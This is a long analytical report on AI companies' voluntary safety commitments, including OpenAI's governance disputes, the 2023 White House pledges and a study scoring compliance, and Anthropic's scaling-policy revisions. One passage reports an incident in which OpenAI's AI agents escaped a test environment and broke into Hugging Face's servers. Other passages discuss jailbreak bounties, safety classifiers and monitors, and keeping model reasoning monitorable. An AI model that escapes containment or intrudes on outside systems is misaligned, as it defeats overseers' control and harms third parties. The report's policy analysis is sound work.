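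The clause is an if-then commitment with loose conditions. OpenAI alone decides whether a rival shares its values and cares enough about safety, and it alone estimates the rival's odds of success. If OpenAI thinks it is ahead or distrusts its rivals, it never has to act. It has never announced that a rival met the conditions, so the clause remains untried.

OpenAI may also have dropped the clause. Altman's *Our principles* contains nothing like it, though he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other laboratories to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (2026), Desmarais concludes that the company will no longer step aside. That is the natural reading, but Altman never mentions the charter or says that the new text replaces it. He promises that OpenAI will be transparent about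 "when, how, and why" its operating principles change, but he does not explain why he left out the charter's best-known commitment.

OpenAI has come closest to the spirit of the clause in September 2026, when it revealed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Amodei had just published an essay asking the industry to slow down, and that Altman quickly supported it. OpenAI also paused some of its own training that summer and autumn. But none of the three companies stopped competing with the others. Competition law might be an obstacle if one of them agreed to stand down for another, and Amodei asked the US government to mediate or at least enable the cooperation.

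### The computing pledge

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, which is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. The team was to learn within four years how to control systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date", for use over those four years.

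OpenAI's pledge of computing power was looser than its number and deadline made it sound. The 20% applied only to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so its share of the company's growing total would shrink every year. OpenAI also didn't say how much the team would get in any one year, or publish figures that would let outsiders check.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That month, Fortune's Jeremy Kahn cited about half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team, who said that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power and that the team never received close to the promised 20%. The pledge ran for four years, so OpenAI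 could in theory have made up the difference later. But this is the clearest case of a broken promise, because OpenAI closed the team that was supposed to receive the computing power and never published how much it had provided.

Other safety staff left around the same time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a critic of the company, estimated that only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained by August 2024 (Fortune, 2024). He described the departures as people "individually giving up" and not as a coordinated protest.

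### Control by a nonprofit board

After 2019, the main safeguard in OpenAI's structure was that the nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit arm. Under the charter, the company's "primary fiduciary duty" was to humanity, and the board could in principle dismiss the chief executive or hold back a product even if investors lost money.

On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman as chief executive. It said that he had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave the public almost no detail. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, most likely for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days. Two of the directors who had voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

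The evidence that commerce defeated safety in this episode is mixed. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the events concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. At the 2026 trial, The Next Web reports, Sutskever testified that he had spent months gathering evidence of what he called a pattern of deception by Altman. Distrust and safety concerns are related explanations, because a board cannot supervise safety if it cannot rely on what its chief executive tells it.

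The board had legal power over the company, but the company could not run without its staff, many of whom held valuable equity. Microsoft, which supplied money and computers, could also offer the staff jobs. A board that expected nearly all of them to leave could not keep both its legal authority and the laboratory it was meant to control.

### The restructuring and the attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have received shares and given up control. Because the nonprofit is a Delaware charity that operates in California, the attorneys general of both states could go to court to protect its charitable purpose.

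In April 2025, former OpenAI employees and outside experts asked the two attorneys general in an open letter to block the plan, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. Less than two weeks earlier, Fortune notes, twelve former employees had asked to submit a brief in Musk's lawsuit, which accused the company of abandoning its mission. On May 5, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and credited discussions with the attorneys general and civic leaders.

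The restructuring went through in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new corporation, and Microsoft 27%. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California did not object, on conditions that included the following:

- The foundation alone appoints and can remove the corporation's directors.
- On safety and security matters, those directors must consider only the mission and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests.
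- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes, up to halting the release of a model.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* and Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* describe how OpenAI had already set up the committee in May 2024, with many of the company's existing directors as members, to make recommendations to the full board. Later that year the company gave the committee authority to delay launches. The agreement with the states made it much harder for OpenAI to remove that authority quietly. The attorneys general reached the agreement without a new AI law by using their existing powers over charities, which applied to OpenAI only because its founders had chosen a nonprofit in 2015.

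Under these conditions, OpenAI still makes most of the judgments itself. The attorneys general do not test models, and outsiders learn little about what the committee considers. The committee's power to halt a release has not been publicly tested against opposition like that of November 2023, when the staff and the main investor opposed the board.

At Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Its trustees may not directly own company stock, whereas OpenAI's foundation owns about a quarter of the company it supervises. But the trust can do little beyond choosing directors. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold, through a company of their own, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, according to Fortune's October 2026 article "Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark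 Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...". The trust has no end date, but the terms that give it power can be amended. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general can require that its assets serve a charitable purpose, as Bonta and Jennings could with OpenAI's.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case, and filed a new one in federal court in August. By then he also owned a competitor, xAI. Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft of assisting the breach. He wanted Altman removed, the restructuring undone, and up to $134 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to The Next Web. Goldman (2026), *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, puts the sum at $150 billion.

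The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, repeatedly said that "you can't steal a charity". According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos. OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever and that Musk had wanted control for himself.

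The jury first had to decide whether Musk had sued in time. The charitable trust claim had a three-year limit, so the breach, or Musk's discovery of it, had to have happened no earlier than about August 2021. Musk argued that the breach was incomplete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had publicly created its for-profit arm in 2019.

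On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, all nine jurors found that the claims had been filed too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the case. Molo plans to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

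OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision substantive and said the jury had found that Musk's stories were "not facts". Calling it substantive is partly fair, since the jurors had to reject Musk's account of when the alleged breach occurred and when he could have known about it. But they stopped at the first question on the verdict form, so they never decided whether the donations had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. The Next Web notes that the case also left open whether donors to a nonprofit AI laboratory can challenge its conversion. California's attorney general, who had the power to challenge it, had declined to join Musk's suit.

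The delay matters for other voluntary promises too. OpenAI changed gradually, in steps that each looked defensible, and it announced most of them. A donor who waits to see where such steps lead may be too late to sue.

### The dismissed safety researchers

Employees are often the only people who can notice that a company is departing from its promises. News broke in early October 2026 that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of an incident it disclosed in July, in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an independent AI evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

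OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It says that its work requires a high degree of trust and, in a statement quoted by CBS News (2026), that a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. The company told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident, and it has not published the specific allegations.

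The researchers dispute this. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information to the press and say they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Their individual accounts differ:

- Korbak reports being told, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was the manner of communicating with METR. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.
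- Wang says the stated reason was access to an executive's email. The company had granted the access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when Wang asked. After opening a sensitive message by accident, Wang reported it within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable enough to monitor. The letter describes senior leaders as supportive and says that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

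Outsiders can't settle this from public information. Companies have legitimate reasons to protect confidential material, and may say little about dismissals for privacy or legal reasons. The researchers have an interest in giving the account that favours them most. Their descriptions are much more detailed than OpenAI's, which makes them easier to check in principle, but the emails and policies that would confirm or refute them are inside the company.

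OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, officially for sharing a document with outside researchers. Aschenbrenner says he was fired rather than warned because of a memo to the board about weak security, an account Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #8*.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter to three internal safety groups at OpenAI, including the Safety and Security Committee, whose powers the attorneys general had written into their conditions a year earlier. They asked the company to keep its models monitorable and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also asked it to honour Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or sharply reducing auditors' access.

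## The 2023 White House commitments and how far companies kept them

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House on July 21, 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI pledged computing power to its superalignment team. These were the first major commitments that leading AI companies made to a government. They are unusually well documented because Wang and colleagues later scored every signatory on each one.

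Eight more companies signed on September 12. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The group included a chipmaker (Nvidia) and a supplier of training data (Scale AI). Apple joined in July 2024.

### What the companies promised

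The full text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In plain words, the companies promised to do the following:

1. Have people inside and outside the company try to make its models misbehave, a practice called red-teaming. The testers should pay significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, a model's ability to copy itself, and societal risks such as bias.
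2. Work towards sharing information about dangers with other companies and governments, and set up or join a forum for developing safety standards.
3. Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws, for example through a "bug bounty" that pays for each valid report.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images through watermarks or records of origin, and provide tools for checking whether the company's system made a particular item.
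6. Publish a report on every significant new model, covering its abilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, safety tests and effects on fairness.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy.
8. Use advanced AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer, and support education about AI.

None of the eight commitments requires a company to hold back a dangerous model. A company could red-team a model, find something alarming, publish the result and still release the model without breaking any of them. Companies first jointly addressed when to withhold a model at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

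The sixth commitment was the easiest to check, because it lists what a public report must contain. Outsiders can also see whether a company runs a bug bounty, although the fourth commitment doesn't specify which flaws the bounty must cover. The third is fairly precise about who may have access to model weights, but only insiders can check compliance. The first lists the risks to test for but doesn't specify how much testing is enough. The seventh has the weakest wording. Companies commit "generally" to aims such as "advancing privacy" and "protecting children", which almost any large technology company could already claim to pursue.

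The coverage was narrow as well, because the commitments that mentioned particular models left out everything the companies had already released.

The White House did not set up a system for monitoring the companies or a penalty for breaking the commitments. It described the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called them a valuable first step that must lead to binding rules. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected such rules to take time, and its lawyers wrote in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that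 the commitments would provide "some measure of accountability" in the meantime. In practice, that accountability depended on journalists and academics choosing to check whether the companies kept their commitments.

### The first anniversary

In July 2024, MIT Technology Review made the first serious attempt to check whether companies had kept the commitments. It asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each one, and all except Inflection replied. According to the Benton Institute's summary of the article, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*, companies were doing more red-teaming and watermarking, but it was unclear what the commitments had changed. There was less evidence of progress on sharing information, rewarding outside reports of flaws and publishing results. Merve Hickok, a University of Michigan lecturer whom the magazine quoted,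 wanted the United States to regulate to protect its citizens' rights (Hindi 2024, in *Hickok*).

*AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, also published in July 2024, by the news site Transformer, was more critical. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI companies' safety work, told the site that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta all ran bug bounties that excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought the fourth commitment was so vague that even a bounty with many exclusions arguably satisfied it. Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the first commitment covers that risk. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor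 to self-copying.

Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week. A whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the launch was safe. This is disturbing if true, but hard to call a breach, because the White House text sets no minimum length for testing.

Several people told Transformer that the commitments were a good start, because companies could adopt them faster than Congress could pass a law and policymakers could see how an idea worked before making it compulsory. But Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, pointed out that companies claimed to have done thorough red-teaming without revealing the results or exactly what they had tested for. Chris Painter of METR, the evaluation nonprofit, said, "Eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth."

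### How the scoring study worked

Wang and colleagues checked more systematically. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the White House text, and scored 16 companies on them. A company earned a point for an indicator if it had published enough evidence by December 31, 2024, to show that it had met the indicator. Its total score was the percentage of the 30 points it earned.

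The researchers used only what the companies had published about themselves, such as blog posts, technical reports and usage policies, and ignored leaks and press reports. They searched for documents by hand and with Perplexity, an AI search service. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, which for OpenAI was o1. They scored Microsoft on its own Phi-4, not on the OpenAI models it also sells.

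Two of the researchers, who both knew the commitments well, scored every pair separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs (75.6%), and all four researchers settled the rest by discussion. One of the main reasons for the disagreements was the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

### The results

The average score was 53.3%, or 256 of the 480 points, according to the body of the latest full version. The abstract of that version gives 52%, and the abstract of the conference version by Wang and colleagues gives 54%.

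OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, or four points out of 30. Scores also varied widely between commitments, as Wang and colleagues found:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Model-weight security | 3 | 23% (17% in the abstract) |
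| Outside reporting of flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

Companies did worst on model-weight security, but the paper is inconsistent about how badly. Its abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero. The body gives 22.9%, and the detailed scores show only 10 companies at zero. The difference comes from Palantir, which the researchers gave all three points by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. Counting Palantir as zero produces the abstract's figures. The 17% is the better figure, since Palantir's default points are not evidence that it secured any model weights.

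Default points also explain much of the 92% score for marking AI-generated content. Half of the companies received these points because their flagship products did not generate sound or images. The other eight averaged about 84%, still the best result for any commitment. Without the default points, the overall average would be about 50%.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. Without the default points, the gap would be about 30 points instead of 24. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the first group's ordinary business. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Inflection signed in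 July but did not belong to the forum, and it scored only 36.7%. This suggests that the kind of company mattered more than when it signed.

Some points were much easier to earn than others. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would have wanted to advertise anyway. All 16 also earned the point for joining a safety forum, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the government's AI testing body. But only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute access to new models before and after release. Only these two showed that their red-teaming covered every risk on the White House's list. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

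### From a phrase to a score

The third commitment includes "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". Wang and colleagues made this phrase an indicator. To earn the point, a company had to show that only authorised staff who needed the weights for their work could access them. Restrictions on data or code were not enough.

OpenAI got the point because it had published a description of AccessManager, an internal service that controls who can use sensitive resources, including model weights. Anthropic got zero because its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically mention restricting access to the weights.

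That zero is weak evidence that Anthropic gave its staff free access to the weights. Under a related indicator, the researchers credited the company with two-party controls, which stop anyone from acting alone, and noted that Anthropic used them specifically to protect model weights. The same evidence fell just short of what the indicator scored zero required.

The researchers seem to have applied the criterion more strictly to some companies than to others. They gave Google the point for a document about how it protects its production services, and their explanation does not mention model weights. Cohere said that only employees who needed access to its cloud infrastructure had it, but the researchers gave it zero because cloud infrastructure is not the same as model weights.

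### What the scores can and cannot show

A point is fairly good evidence that a company did something relevant, but a zero could mean that it did nothing, did too little, or did the work without telling the public.

Wang and colleagues treated silence as failure for several reasons. The companies had made their promises publicly and said they supported transparency. Each company also decided what to publish and so controlled its own score, which the researchers thought made comparisons fairer. They also believed that most companies could reveal more without harming their finances, reputation or security.

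The researchers acknowledge that a company might keep a commitment without publishing the evidence, because they read only the sixth commitment as requiring publication. But under the first commitment, companies also agreed to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in their public reports. A company's failure to publish anything about red-teaming is therefore stronger evidence of a broken commitment than its failure to publish anything about insider threats.

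Security is the hardest case for disclosure, because a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief. The researchers accept this, but they point out that at least one company met each of the three weight-security indicators, so others could probably disclose as much. Their argument is convincing for basic facts that reveal little, such as whether a company has an insider-threat programme, but explaining how the programme detects people could make it useless.

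Apple's last place is not very informative, because the company had signed the commitments only about five months before the cutoff. For example, Apple had said it would label AI-generated images in their metadata, but the researchers found no evidence that it had started.

OpenAI's first place in the ranking is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues gave it both points for bug bounties, writing that it had expanded its programme to include problems with its models. Transformer had reported in July 2024 that the programme excluded such problems. A later change to the programme is unlikely to explain the conflict, because the researchers cite an OpenAI document from 2023. Without those two points, OpenAI's score would fall to 76.7% and Anthropic would rank first.

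Every indicator counts equally, so public reporting is worth seven points and outside reporting of flaws only two. Weighting the eight commitments equally would lower the overall average to 49%. The researchers also credited a constructive step even when a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

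More importantly, the study cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. It has no comparison group of companies that did not sign, and no scores from before July 2023. Companies clearly earned some points for earlier work. Meta earned two points under the eighth commitment for a climate research partnership and a free AI course, based on documents from 2022. Salesforce earned its child-protection point based on evidence from 2019. A company that promised to continue its existing practices could score well without changing anything.

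### What the researchers recommended

Wang and colleagues wanted future commitments to require evidence from the start. For example, six months after signing, companies could publish a report explaining what they had done to keep each promise and which of those steps they would not have taken without the commitments. The second part would help with the missing comparison group, although companies would have a reason to exaggerate the effect.

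Their review of the companies' progress reports shows why a common format would help. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure, since the sixth commitment already covered publication. Salesforce took credit for a bug bounty without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems.

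The researchers cited the White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse as an example of pledges tailored to different companies. Under these commitments, Meta and Microsoft had separate obligations that reflected the platforms they ran. The researchers also praised Anthropic for a web page that listed all its voluntary commitments and linked them to its actions.

### After the change of administration

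President Trump rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI after returning to office in January 2025. The companies' commitments were separate from the order, and Wang and colleagues note that they remained in place. But the officials who had secured the commitments were gone and had left nobody responsible for following up.

Within weeks, news outlets reported that Anthropic had apparently removed the commitments from its website. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* attributes the discovery to The Midas Project, a watchdog group, and adds that Anthropic kept the separate commitments on image-based sexual abuse. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination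 From Website* (2025).

Anthropic's own records do not make clear what happened. An archived copy of the page includes the White House commitments in a list of eight (Anthropic, 2024). The copy is dated November 2024 but mentions a project that Anthropic launched in February 2025, so it could be from before or after the reported removal.

Much of the promised conduct continued anyway. In July 2026, Anthropic still described outside testing of its models, bug bounties, published model reports and cooperation with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. But it linked these practices to other voluntary agreements, such as the Seoul commitments, and had also written a separate framework to comply with new legal requirements. Outsiders cannot tell how much the 2023 promises still contributed.

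The 2023 commitments may still formally be in force alongside the separate White House accord of September 2026. The 2023 text says they last until there are regulations on "substantially the same issues", but it does not specify whether a state law would count or who would decide.

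## Company safety frameworks and the promise to hold back dangerous models

Some of the companies that made commitments to the White House in 2023 separately promised to withhold dangerous models, which those commitments did not require. They made this promise in safety frameworks, documents that set out which capabilities a developer treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024.

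Rost compares six AI governance arrangements and rates the laboratories' voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design. He included them anyway because in practice they govern the most capable AI systems. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the laboratories' safety frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

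### How a framework works

A framework is a set of if-then commitments, and a developer applies each of them in four steps.

1. The developer names a capability that would make severe harm much more likely, such as helping a novice build a known biological weapon. This is the capability threshold.
2. Staff test each new model for that capability. A model can do badly simply because the testers asked badly, so they are supposed to draw out its best performance.
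3. If the model reaches the threshold, or the developer can't rule out that it has, certain safeguards become compulsory. Some guard against misuse, such as filters on the model's answers. Others protect the model weights from theft.
4. The developer compares the safeguards it has with those it needs, then releases the model, delays it or stops developing it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI will not deploy a model with a High capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. For a Critical capability, it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Critical threshold exists because a model can do damage before it is released, for example if someone steals it or it escapes a test environment.

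OpenAI's own people make the decisions. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. Much depends on these people's judgment, since no test score can establish that a risk is "sufficiently" small.

### One biological-weapons threshold

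Anthropic, for example, went through all four steps in public with Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. Its policy at the time had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached this threshold needed protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3.

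In one test, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some using only the internet and others also using the model with its safeguards removed. The second group's plans scored about two and a half times as high, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models crossed the threshold, but it concluded that it could not do so for this one, so it applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution.

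Anthropic (2026) still publishes the plan for those protections that it drew up in October 2024. The plan has four layers against misuse:

- The company vets customers who need looser filters for legitimate work.
- Classifiers, which are smaller AI models trained to spot dangerous content, check requests and answers as they appear.
- Slower monitors re-examine suspicious conversations afterwards.
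- Staff patch new jailbreaks quickly once someone finds them.

The plan guards against theft by making access to the weights temporary and subject to another employee's approval, and by using decoys, such as fake model weights, to reveal intruders. Anthropic judged that the protections it had built were good enough, so it released the model.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic had made the security standard easier to meet. The old version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders, along with insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. It may have been realistic, since a skilled employee with legitimate access is very hard to stop. But a safeguard constrains a company less if the company can redefine it shortly before it has to comply.

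The filters also had a large gap. Anthropic's classifiers did not cover 133 million contractor chats from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That figure doesn't mean that any contractor was looking for help with a weapon. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in August 2026, and an outsider would have had little chance of discovering it because it was in the company's internal systems.

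### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral in France, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, two organisations in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI in China. Four more companies joined later.

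Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set out thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. If a company could not keep the risks below those thresholds, it promised not to develop or deploy the model. This was the first time so many companies had jointly accepted, at least on paper, that they might have to give up a model.

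Many of the 20 companies missed the deadline. METR compared the published frameworks in 2025, after the Paris summit, and found 12, so at least eight companies were late or never published one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* does not count how many of the 12 were on time, so more than eight companies may have missed the deadline.

A company could also publish a framework without fully keeping the promise. All 12 frameworks covered safeguards for released models and 11 covered the security of model weights, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine. Cohere's and Nvidia's were among those without them. The Seoul text allowed companies to define intolerable risk in other ways, and a company without thresholds could argue that it had done so. But without a stated capability, it is hard to tell when the company's promise to stop would take effect. By contrast,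 xAI and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, relied heavily on benchmark scores. An outsider can check a score more easily than a verbal description, though a model might pass the benchmark and still be dangerous.

The signatories set no penalty for missing the deadline and gave nobody the job of enforcing it.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matched levels of capability with levels of protection. If the protections fell behind, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the policy's text as quoted in PC Gamer. Anthropic would have to stop even if its competitors carried on.

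Anthropic released version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024, along with a short list of its own failures. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that these failures had created minimal risk at most. Few companies volunteer such details, and disclosing them made the policy more credible. However, Anthropic responded to the late tests by extending the interval from three months to six, which it said would avoid rushed work.

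By early 2026, it was getting harder to tell whether models had crossed a different threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level work in AI research. On February 10, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than the company would like. If a model did cross the threshold, Anthropic would have to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own.

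Two weeks later, on February 24, Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens with recommendations for the industry as a whole. The company's own duties are now mainly about disclosure. It must publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports on all its deployed models, and the policy sets rules for when outsiders review those reports. After questions from readers, Anthropic added in April that it would "remain free to take measures such as pausing".

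Anthropic gave several reasons:

- A lone pause might make things worse. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's argument that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" if careful ones stopped.
- Competition had increased and effective regulation had not arrived, as Anthropic told Business Insider, according to Firstpost.
- The industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for when it wrote the first policy.
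- A fixed trigger was too rigid. One board member did not want the company "tying [ourselves] to the mast", in a phrase that Semafor quotes.

The first reason is serious, because if several rivals are close behind and less careful, a pause by one company mostly changes who is in front. But Anthropic could have foreseen this when it made the promise in 2023, and a company that intends to pause only if others do should say so at the start. The board member's metaphor is also an argument against the change, since Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. Investors, customers and staff had reason to value the original promise because it would apply when stopping was expensive.

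Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some of them now think that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Anthropic announced the change openly and never publicly declared that a model had triggered the pause, so nobody can point to a moment when it was obliged to stop and kept going. Critics object that a promise to pause has little value if the company withdraws it as the conditions for pausing get closer.

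In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed nine criticisms of Anthropic, including the lost commitment, the company's heavy spending on automating AI research, and a draft federal bill that would override parts of state law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply from Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Amodei accepted that some of the episodes were mistakes but defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility. He listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety that year, including supporting California's AI law and building strong biological safeguards, and argued that a company has far more influence on industry standards if it is at the frontier.

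That argument did not satisfy the people who signed a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision on pausing. According to The Next Web's November 2026 article "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO", the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories could agree that Anthropic's reputation for safety was undeserved, but such a mixed group probably didn't agree on what the company should do instead. Those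 who want faster development, for example, have little reason to regret losing the pause clause.

### Clauses about competitors

Even Anthropic's earlier policy, version 2.0, allowed the company to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its requirements, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

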